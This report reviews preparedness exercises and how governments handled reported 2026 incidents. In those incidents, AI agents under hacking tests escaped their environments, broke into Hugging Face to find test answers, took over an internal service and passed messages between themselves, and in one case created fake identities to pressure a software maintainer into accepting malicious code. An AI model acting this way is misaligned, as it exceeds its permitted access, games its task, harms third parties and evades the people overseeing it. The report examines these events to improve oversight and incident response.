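Louisiana's planners asked for federal money in August 2000, two years after a hurricane had narrowly missed New Orleans. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did not find enough for an exercise until 2004, and the state had to spend it by the end of September. Planners usually write a plan and then test it, but Louisiana's had only weeks to prepare, so they held the exercise first and turned the players' discussions into a draft plan.

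Players worked from a forecast of widespread flooding, failing hospital generators, and 200,000 to 300,000 people who would need evacuating after the storm hit. The forecast was a good guide to the kinds of problems Katrina would cause, but not to the death toll, which was under 2,000.

The planners had also wanted to cover evacuation before the storm. FEMA thought the proposal cost too much, so state officials cut evacuation and five other topics from a list of 14. The officials believed existing plans covered evacuation, although a 2002 FEMA study had found that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport of their own.

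A follow-up session planned for September 2004 never took place because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel. When planners met in July 2005 to discuss transport, they reported being less than 10% done with planning for buses and passengers. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. Katrina hit a month later, and no level of government had arranged the buses.

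The committee criticises Louisiana for not paying the $15,000 itself. An earlier meeting would have helped, but the planners who met in July 2005 already knew what was missing, and by then they needed signed contracts and trained drivers more than another workshop.

The draft plan did improve part of the response. It called for rescue crews to take people from flooded areas to dry ground, where other teams would collect them for medical screening. During Katrina, crews rescued thousands of people this way, but there was often no transport from the dry ground, and some people waited for days without food or water. The part of the plan that agencies could carry out with their own boats and crews worked much better than the part that depended on buses. The rescues are stronger evidence that the exercise helped than the praise from FEMA officials and the contractor that ran it, who had reputations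 to protect.

### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

Players in Crimson Contagion found that HHS, which was supposed to lead the federal response to a pandemic, couldn't assign tasks to other departments or pay them for their help. HHS estimated that it would immediately need more than $10 billion in new money. The country also lacked the factories and raw materials to make enough vaccines, syringes and masks.

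Other problems were much easier to fix. States didn't know which channel to use to request supplies. HHS and FEMA each sent briefings to the White House, and people were confused about which were official. Players were also unsure whether the president could declare an emergency for a pandemic under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law. Government lawyers could have settled that question before anyone fell ill. President Trump made such a declaration in March 2020.

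HHS asked its partners to agree on solutions and write them into their policies and plans. The official in charge signed that request on 9 December 2019, and the first US case of COVID-19 was confirmed on 20 January 2020. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. That criticism is fair for the confusion over briefings, but nobody could have built a mask industry in the five months between the exercise and the first confirmed case.

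Many of the problems were older, however. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 74 biological-threat exercises that federal agencies held jointly from 2009 to 2019 in *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021). It examined 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks, which contained more than 500 findings. The agencies did not routinely work together to identify patterns in such findings or their root causes. If three exercises in a row showed that states couldn't get answers about supplies, each could lead to a small correction without anybody asking why the problem kept coming back.

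The scenario also left out some of the hardest parts of the real pandemic. Flu drugs worked against the invented virus, and the government had a stockpiled vaccine that could serve as a first dose. Neither was true of COVID-19. Play began 47 days after the first US case, which in the real pandemic would have been 7 March 2020. By then, a faulty test had left health officials largely unable to track the virus's spread for several weeks. An exercise that started with the first US case might have made players consider what they would do without a working test.

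Researchers could estimate whether the exercise helped by comparing the 12 states that took part with the 38 that did not, for instance on how quickly they set up a single contact for supply requests. They would have to account for HHS not choosing the states at random and for some states, such as New York, facing the virus earlier than others.

### Cygnus and the lessons nobody finished

British officials had more than three years to act on Exercise Cygnus. Its report concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals, care homes and services for handling the dead could not expand fast enough, and that organisations were planning without reference to each other.

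Ministers discussed pandemic flu at a National Security Council subcommittee in February 2017, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that nobody mentioned Cygnus's main conclusion. The ministers did agree to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for different kinds of pandemic, and taking more radical steps to slow a virus. The subcommittee never met again. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, whose work plan left out all three ideas.

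The board was due to finish by early 2018. It was already late when the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the EU without a deal. The board then didn't meet for a year. It had drafted emergency legislation and done some of the work on excess deaths. In June 2020, after the first wave of COVID-19, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

Staff shortages explain some of this delay, but the Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. The Inquiry also blamed complicated lines of responsibility, rapid turnover of officials and ministers, and a habit of producing plans and guidance instead of building the capacity to deal with an outbreak. The minister Oliver Dowden said Yellowhammer helped in one respect, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy when the virus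 arrived. He had a reason to defend the decision, but spare staff are useful in almost any emergency, including ones that no exercise has covered.

Acting on all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus still wouldn't have fully prepared the UK. The exercise began in the seventh week of a flu pandemic, so players never had to try to stop the virus early on. Eight months earlier, a smaller exercise called Alice had dealt with an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Its players discussed quarantine and asked how South Korea had contained MERS. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and neither the briefing paper nor the quarantine plan was complete when COVID-19 arrived.

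Nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered the Cygnus and Alice exercises together and asked how the country might slow a new disease that spread as widely as flu. Few outsiders could have done so, since only eight of 42 local emergency forums took part in Cygnus and the Local Government Association did not learn about Alice until autumn 2022, through the Inquiry. The association's chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

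An exercise on the SARS virus in June 2003 had already found some of the same weaknesses, in contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. British exercises were fairly good at finding problems, and they found some of them repeatedly.

### A rehearsal two months before a bombing

People may also respond better because they have practised, even if nobody fixes the plan. This is hard to study because major emergencies are rare and researchers can't know which exercise will come shortly before one. Health staff in Manchester happened to hold two exercises in March 2017, shortly before a major attack. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena and left 116 more needing medical treatment.

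*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise felt significantly better prepared by their training than the other 50 did. This was the only significant difference among 18 measures, and it was large enough that it is unlikely to be luck. But the two groups gave similar ratings to their own performance, to their organisation's coordination and communication, and to how clear their roles were.

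Everyone may have benefited from the exercises, including staff who hadn't taken part, so the small gap in performance doesn't prove that the rehearsals were useless. The exercises had tested a new plan for sending set numbers of casualties to each hospital. Managers used it on the night because the rehearsal had shown that hospitals could cope, and staff who hadn't rehearsed followed it alongside those who had. One hospital had improved its blood supply arrangements after the exercise. A doctor also said they had learned from the rehearsal to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, which saved lives.

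The type of exercise seems to have mattered. One was a tabletop exercise, and in the other, staff worked through 187 simulated casualties in real time. Of the 20 people who attended only the real-time exercise, 19 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with two of the five who attended only the tabletop exercise. These numbers are tiny, and the tabletop exercise was mainly for commanders, while most people in the survey did hands-on work. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that two hours of discussion prepares people as well as a rehearsal does.

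The evidence that the exercises improved the response consists of what staff said about themselves months later, so Skryabina and colleagues overstate it when they call their results "strong objective evidence." Three of the five researchers worked for the Public Health England department responsible for emergency response, though not on the teams that delivered the exercises. The study also covers only health workers, so it leaves out the fire crews, who took about two hours to reach the arena.

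### What researchers usually measure

Most research on exercises doesn't examine how participants respond to a real emergency afterwards. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 studies with useful evidence on how to design exercises for public health agencies. Ten of them described a single exercise. The evidence came mostly from surveys of participants and organisers' reflections, and only six studies explained their methods well enough to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

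Another review, *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, found only four studies that had evaluated the performance of a whole system, and some of those relied on participants' opinions. It also describes a real outbreak that began just after a training programme. The professionals involved said they had managed it well because they had got to know each other during the training.

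Surveys are popular because they are cheap and quick. An organiser can ask the same questions before and after a session and report that knowledge or confidence went up. Such a survey can show that players now know which agency leads a response, but not whether that agency would respond when called or whether players will still remember in a year. One of the 15 studies followed up with participants after one month and six months, a simple improvement that few organisers make.

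Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014) pointed out in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* that there was little research on how data from simulated emergencies support conclusions about real ones. There is still no standard score that a government could use to measure how much its response has improved since the last exercise.

Chambers and colleagues recommend choosing one main aim for each exercise, since an exercise meant to train people may be poor at testing them. They also recommend asking players for specific decisions, such as whether to close schools today, and holding one debrief immediately and another a few weeks later. Junior staff may hesitate to admit a mistake in front of their bosses, so one study suggested putting people of similar rank in small groups and having the groups report to each other.

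### What predicts success in a cyber exercise?

Computer-based exercises can record what players do as well as what they think of the session. Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, studied 23 teams with 76 members, most of them students, in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Each team played the staff who respond to cyberattacks on a large organisation and had about 90 minutes to complete up to 18 tasks, such as tracing a suspicious connection or advising a user whose account attackers had taken over.

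The researchers sorted the tasks and the teams' emails by the kind of thinking involved, from remembering a fact to evaluating evidence or creating something new. Teams did worse when their emails didn't match the task. For example, a task might require a team to judge whether to inform the national cyber agency, while the team only acknowledged the problem in its emails. Each step of mismatch cut the odds of completing the task by about a third. A team with a 70% chance of success would drop to about 60% after one step and 50% after two.

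This was a weak predictor. Together with the other factors measured in that analysis, it explained only about 4% of the differences in success. A computer model that used the full text of the emails and the record of the teams' actions predicted success much better. Given one completed task and one failed task, it rated the completed one as more likely to succeed about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the emails or only the actions, it did so about 73% of the time.

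Organisers of AI exercises would benefit from keeping the messages and the log of actions. The log might show, for example, that a group spent 25 minutes asking for information it already had, where a notetaker may write only that it "discussed containment". Organisers could use this detail to step in during the exercise or choose what to practise next. However, Borchers and colleagues measured success only inside the exercise, so nobody knows whether the teams that completed the most tasks would cope best with a real attack.

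### False confidence

Critics can reasonably argue that exercises make officials feel more prepared than they are. The Manchester survey found a clear difference in how prepared people felt but none in how well they thought they had performed. Officials announcing the results of the Hurricane Pam exercise in July 2004 said Louisiana was now more prepared, according to the weather blog AlabamaWX's *On This Date in 2004* (2017). The official who directed Crimson Contagion wrote that it had shown "a national commitment to excellence that will translate into lives saved". By late March 2020, less than four months later, states were competing for masks.

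An exercise can also replace the work it was meant to start. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that governments had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, which "became an end in themselves". Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he found it "reassuring" to hear about Cygnus and the board that was dealing with it, but four months after he took the job, the board stopped meeting for a year.

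But the report on Cygnus had said bluntly that the country wasn't ready. Hancock took comfort from the committee that officials set up afterwards. Without the exercise, that committee wouldn't have existed, but the hospitals would have been just as unprepared. Real emergencies can mislead people too. The Inquiry found that the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 had given British governments a false sense of security, and players in Cygnus relied on their memories of it instead of consulting the plans.

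Confidence can also be useful. Managers in Manchester needed some before they would use a new plan on a night when people were dying. But confidence is dangerous when nobody has checked whether it is justified. One way to check is to have players guess how long it takes to reach the right person at an AI company and then make the call.

Exercises also have two benefits that don't depend on anyone writing a good report. People meet the colleagues they will need in an emergency, as they did in the training programme that preceded the outbreak. Exercises can also reveal expensive problems at low cost. FEMA had committed a little over $1.5 million to Hurricane Pam by the time Katrina struck. The exercise showed planners that they had no drivers for the buses, which was well worth the money provided someone then hired them.

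Working relationships formed in an exercise may not last, because officials change jobs and an AI company can reorganise its security team within months. If exercises help mainly by introducing people to each other, a short session every few months will probably do more good than a large one every few years.

### Owners, deadlines and a second test

Nobody seems to have tested follow-up methods in a controlled trial, so the advice on them rests mainly on what went wrong after past exercises. The simplest method is to assign every action to a named person or office, which the British health department failed to do after Exercise Alice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six months, a plan naming who will take each step. It also recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and outside experts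 to challenge the planning. The UK government has said it will monitor how it carries out the commitments it made in response.

A deadline doesn't achieve much unless somebody notices when it passes. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had a deadline, and two ministers simply wrote to colleagues that there was more to do. Actions also need to be specific enough to check. The ones in the right-hand column below are invented:

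| Weakness | Action that is easy to leave unfinished | Action that somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| No drivers for evacuation buses | Continue transport planning | The city trains 1,200 drivers by 1 June and calls in 50 of them one Sunday |
| Care homes can't take extra patients | Review capacity in social care | Each council lists its spare beds by March, and an inspector visits ten councils |
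| Two agencies brief the White House | Improve coordination | One agency sends the briefing from 1 May, and the other stops |
| Ministers don't know who can order an AI system shut down | Clarify responsibilities | A named lawyer gives duty officers a one-page list, and somebody phones one at 3 a.m. to ask who signs |

Publishing all this can discourage officials from admitting mistakes. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list concerns about liability among the barriers to insightful after-action reports. Governments could publish the weaknesses, actions and deadlines without revealing who said what. Some weaknesses, such as a flaw that lets outsiders into a hospital network, would have to stay secret until they were fixed, but a parliamentary committee could still check on progress in private.

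Repeating an exercise with the same problem in it is the most direct way to find out whether a fix worked. Organisers could introduce the problem without warning and see whether the players still fail. They should also change part of the scenario, because officials who have prepared for flu may otherwise improve only at handling flu.

Think tanks organise many AI exercises, which makes it harder to turn the findings into changes. RAND, for example, can recommend that a department list its vulnerable machines but can't order it to, so someone from the government would have to take on the task before the session ends. CISA had the authority to turn its two exercises into a playbook, but the British experience shows that a document may change little. Three years is also a long time to wait for the next exercise when new AI models come out every few months. A government could test individual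 fixes several times a year with a phone call or a one-hour drill, and use the large exercise to find new problems.

Governments could also test which kinds of follow-up work best. For example, 40 cities could hold the same exercise on an AI-driven cyberattack. Half, chosen at random, would then have to publish who is responsible for each corrective action and its deadline, while the rest would follow up as usual. Six months later, inspectors who don't know which group each city belongs to would visit unannounced and check ten fixes in each city. This would cost little more than the exercises themselves.

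## How did governments respond to the real AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI discovered about a week later that the attackers were its own agents.

The incident was far milder than the attack on Los Angeles in Robot Insurgency, since nobody died and no essential service failed. But it was a real case of lost control, and a company had to defend itself before anyone knew the cause, so it is a useful check on what players in the exercises expected.

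### Who knew what, and when?

The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the agents could do. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test and broke in to get them. They copied some internal data and private code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models the public uses.

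The two companies' accounts give this sequence:

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, and they let it continue | – |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and rebuild it | – |
| 7 to 8 July | Testing resumes, and agents reach the internet | – |
| 11 to 13 July | Nobody notices the attack | Agents break in; the company detects and stops them |
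| 16 July | – | The company announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is safe | – |
| 19 July | A third alert; about five and a half hours later, staff begin stopping the test | – |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and get in touch | Staff recognise the credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | – |
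| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | – |

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. In June the staff on call traced odd network activity to the test and advised there was no need to stop it. In July they treated the takeover of the internal service as a security fault, fixed it and carried on. The agents had also been leaving each other messages since May, but the leaders of incident response didn't yet see how much that mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

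When OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke on 17 July, OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. Three days later, they took less than a day to connect their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

OpenAI's first public account was more favourable to the company. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the 19 July alert, but staff didn't connect it to Hugging Face until the next day, and the announcement didn't mention the two earlier alerts.

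### What did the American agencies do?

The FBI probably heard about the incident first. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Hugging Face called the bureau before OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters couldn't establish whether it had opened an investigation. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), which describes what was still unknown in late July, points out that the FBI's involvement would imply a separate timeline inside the federal government, which nobody has published.

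OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the affected companies, but no government agency. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The official didn't say whether the briefing came before OpenAI's public announcement.

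Less than six weeks earlier, the government had taken two Anthropic models offline in an evening over a concern it didn't explain. This time a model had actually broken into another company, and the government watched without intervening. One reasonable explanation is that an order to stop the research model would have achieved little, because OpenAI was already shutting it down and had no outside customers for it. But that explains only part of the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the break-in, and OpenAI was selling a version of that model with its safeguards on.

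CISA had written the playbook for sharing information about AI incidents, but it was poorly prepared to use it. In May, an industry source told Axios that the agency was short of resources and leadership, and another described it as "at the table, not in the game" (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). The companies' accounts don't mention a call to CISA, so it is unclear whether the contacts it made at OpenAI in 2024 helped. Congress could find out by asking CISA and OpenAI for their phone records from that week.

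The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had problems too. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought a new executive order had given another group the work CAISI was already doing. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI. The centre may still have helped in private, but outsiders lost a possible independent source of information about developers' models.

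One official, Pete Waterman, tried to use the government's buying power. He directs FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. MeriTalk reports that on 23 July he told companies they shouldn't be selling to the government if they couldn't respond to AI-driven threats at machine speed.

### A government institute has its own incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was responsible for the next incident. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents in a hacking test had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

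These actions occurred in ten of 122 runs. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five of its 43 runs. That rate is a poor guide to how often it would misbehave elsewhere, because the agents had open internet access and no filters against hacking, some had instructions that made the task look impossible, and later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

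AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It then told GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and warn the people they had contacted. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had, but OpenAI had announced its own incident a week before, which gave anyone watching a similar test good reason to take an alert seriously.

The timing also counts against AISI because the unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, in a test that still combined internet access with disabled filters. AISI acknowledges that it didn't reconsider that combination quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, so the agents could act for up to three days before anyone noticed.

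Anthropic also disclosed incidents. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post says that some Anthropic models had hacked into three companies' systems. Anthropic has since revealed another case, the fourth of its kind according to a video with CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AISI disclosed its own incident on 4 August, and a second testing organisation reported other cases the same day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that some of the attempts to compromise other organisations' systems succeeded.

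There were so many cases in one summer that the break-in at Hugging Face was clearly not an isolated accident at one careless company. But most of the known cases come from tests of hacking ability, in which people asked the models to attack something, so they are weaker evidence about what an agent would do while booking hospital staff or ordering supplies.

### Did the crisis open a window for new rules?

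Chatham House had argued that fast progress on international agreements might be possible only in a crisis, and Smith and colleagues expected the US government to make much of its AI policy during crises. The months after July were a small test of both ideas.

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Much of the text was probably ready by then, since two days is very little time to write such a bill and Lieu had also been citing the June shutdown. That would support the advice to draft rules before a crisis. A second proposal that week would have had the Commerce Department accredit outside auditors, according to a news report on the website of Lieu's office.

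On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the US House subcommittee on cybersecurity wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing, concerned that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask which reporting requirements cover such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from companies are still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

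The US Federal Trade Commission went further, because it can compel companies to answer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The investigation could produce the fullest record of what the companies knew, but a consumer protection agency is conducting it after the event, and it doesn't require anyone to report the next escape.

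The White House had the best opportunity to create a process for publicly reporting incidents, because it was finishing a voluntary framework for testing frontier models when the incident happened. It showed companies the final version in early August. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the document contained no such process, and that attendees couldn't photograph it, so companies were working partly from memory. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

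The framework might not have covered the July case anyway, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, recommend clarifying that the framework applies when a company starts using a model internally, not only before a planned release.

By early December, Congress had not passed any of the bills. The response so far consisted of proposals, investigations and the voluntary guidance on AI incidents that US agencies published in October, with no binding federal rule. The Jerusalem Post reported that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, both blamed the weak response on the president's closeness to the technology industry.

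Worse events may still open a window for new laws. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people. The break-in at Hugging Face compromised some data, took up a lot of staff time and damaged OpenAI's reputation. Four months is also a short time for ordinary legislation. Still, the case suggests that an alarming incident without victims isn't enough, so planners shouldn't count on one to bring the laws they want.

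### What had the exercises foreseen?

Players in the exercises named dozens of needs, so anyone looking back can find some that fit the incidents of 2026. Those incidents were few, closely related and mild. They don't test what players said about shutting down machines across a country, restoring essential services or calling Beijing, because nobody had to do any of these things. The incidents are relevant to five expectations.

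Robot Insurgency players found it hard to advise the president without knowing who was attacking. Hugging Face had the same problem on 16 July, when it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they used. In its announcement, the company raised the possibility of a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, but not of a developer's test gone wrong. An official reading the announcement could easily have suspected criminals or a hostile state.

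However, Hugging Face didn't need to know who was responsible to defend itself. It closed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. These were the "no-regret" measures that players had looked for, because they would have made sense against any attacker. Attribution would have mattered much more if the government had been considering retaliation. Two companies identified the source by comparing what they had found. Players had asked for better technical analysis, but a quick way for a victim to ask every large developer "is this yours?" might have been more useful here. Covino and colleagues propose something similar, an exchange through which model and cloud companies would detect and disrupt hostile agents together.

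The real case matched the exercises most closely in its dependence on the developer for information. In the European exercises, officials relied on what FlowGPT's developer chose to tell them. In the real case, the public didn't get OpenAI's full account, including the alert of 27 June, until the company published its technical report two months later.

OpenAI brought in outside reviewers from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, who published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to review only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period begins after the first two alerts and ends before the third, so the review couldn't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner. In September, Fortune (2026) described another episode, in which OpenAI agents had used a German wiki. Researchers believed that employees had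 probably noticed and shut the agents down, but OpenAI had apparently not disclosed the episode.

Hugging Face, the victim, published its own timeline, so officials and other outsiders in 2026 could check part of OpenAI's story against it. The European players had no such source, and officials would have lacked one too if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems.

The FBI, the White House technology office, CISA and CAISI each had some claim to be involved, but no public account shows any of them in charge. President Trump named a leader for AI emergencies only in October. Players in the exercises had feared this kind of confusion over who leads, but it did little harm here because Hugging Face ended the attack before the federal government had anything to decide. The incident doesn't show how the agencies would have managed if the AI agents had still been spreading.

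European players lost time debating when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis. The decision that mattered at OpenAI was also about a threshold. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the staff on call decided that strange behaviour in a test wasn't serious enough to stop the test.

OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had set thresholds for escalating a problem. In its technical report, the company now promises new thresholds for AI systems that try to get around their limits, along with a clear statement of who may pause a test. Its earlier plan didn't fit this kind of event. An afternoon's drill built around an agent that behaves oddly but does no harm might have exposed the gap.

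Covino and colleagues think the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, and no federal law required developers to report incidents with internal models. An AI system could therefore attack another company without any American AI law clearly requiring its developer to tell the government.

**Public reaction.** Some Robot Insurgency players worried that panic would hinder the response. The July attack was over before the public heard about it, and the reaction was mostly criticism of OpenAI and the White House. That is closer to the political trouble that AI executives have been planning for. But with no deaths or power cuts, people had little reason to panic, so the players' worry remains untested.

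### What had they missed?

The exercises treated safeguards on AI models as protection, but at Hugging Face they also hindered the defenders. Its staff needed AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours. It says this would usually take days.

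This almost reverses the second turn of the European scenario, where an open-weight model helped only the criminals. It also complicates the rivalry in the American exercises. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company, which defended itself with a Chinese one. Robot Insurgency players said that defence would require AI, but they don't seem to have considered that the AI might refuse to help. A government can fix this fairly cheaply by giving its incident responders unrestricted access to a capable model and checking every few months that the access still works.

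In the exercises, governments respond to emergencies rather than cause them. AISI, however, had to investigate itself, notify the people affected and decide what to publish, while still being the body others would ask for advice on such incidents. It plans an outside review by METR. A country whose testing institute might cause an emergency should decide beforehand who would investigate.

CNN reported on 18 September that an intelligence report written by an AI system the government was using had led US forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship. In RAND's sessions, a human expert briefs the players and answers their questions about the facts, so they have little reason to doubt what they are told. Organisers could have an AI model write part of the briefing, leave one serious error in it, and see whether anybody asks for the sources before recommending a military response.

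Finally, the scenarios start too late. Robot Insurgency opens with 26 people dead, when everyone in the room already knows there is a crisis. OpenAI's best opportunity came on 27 June, when staff received an alert that looked routine to them. An exercise about that moment would need engineers and duty managers instead of cabinet members. The organisers could give them ten alerts, nine of them harmless, and make it expensive to stop a test. The organisers would learn how often staff pick out the alert that matters, and whether anyone feels entitled to wake an executive about it.
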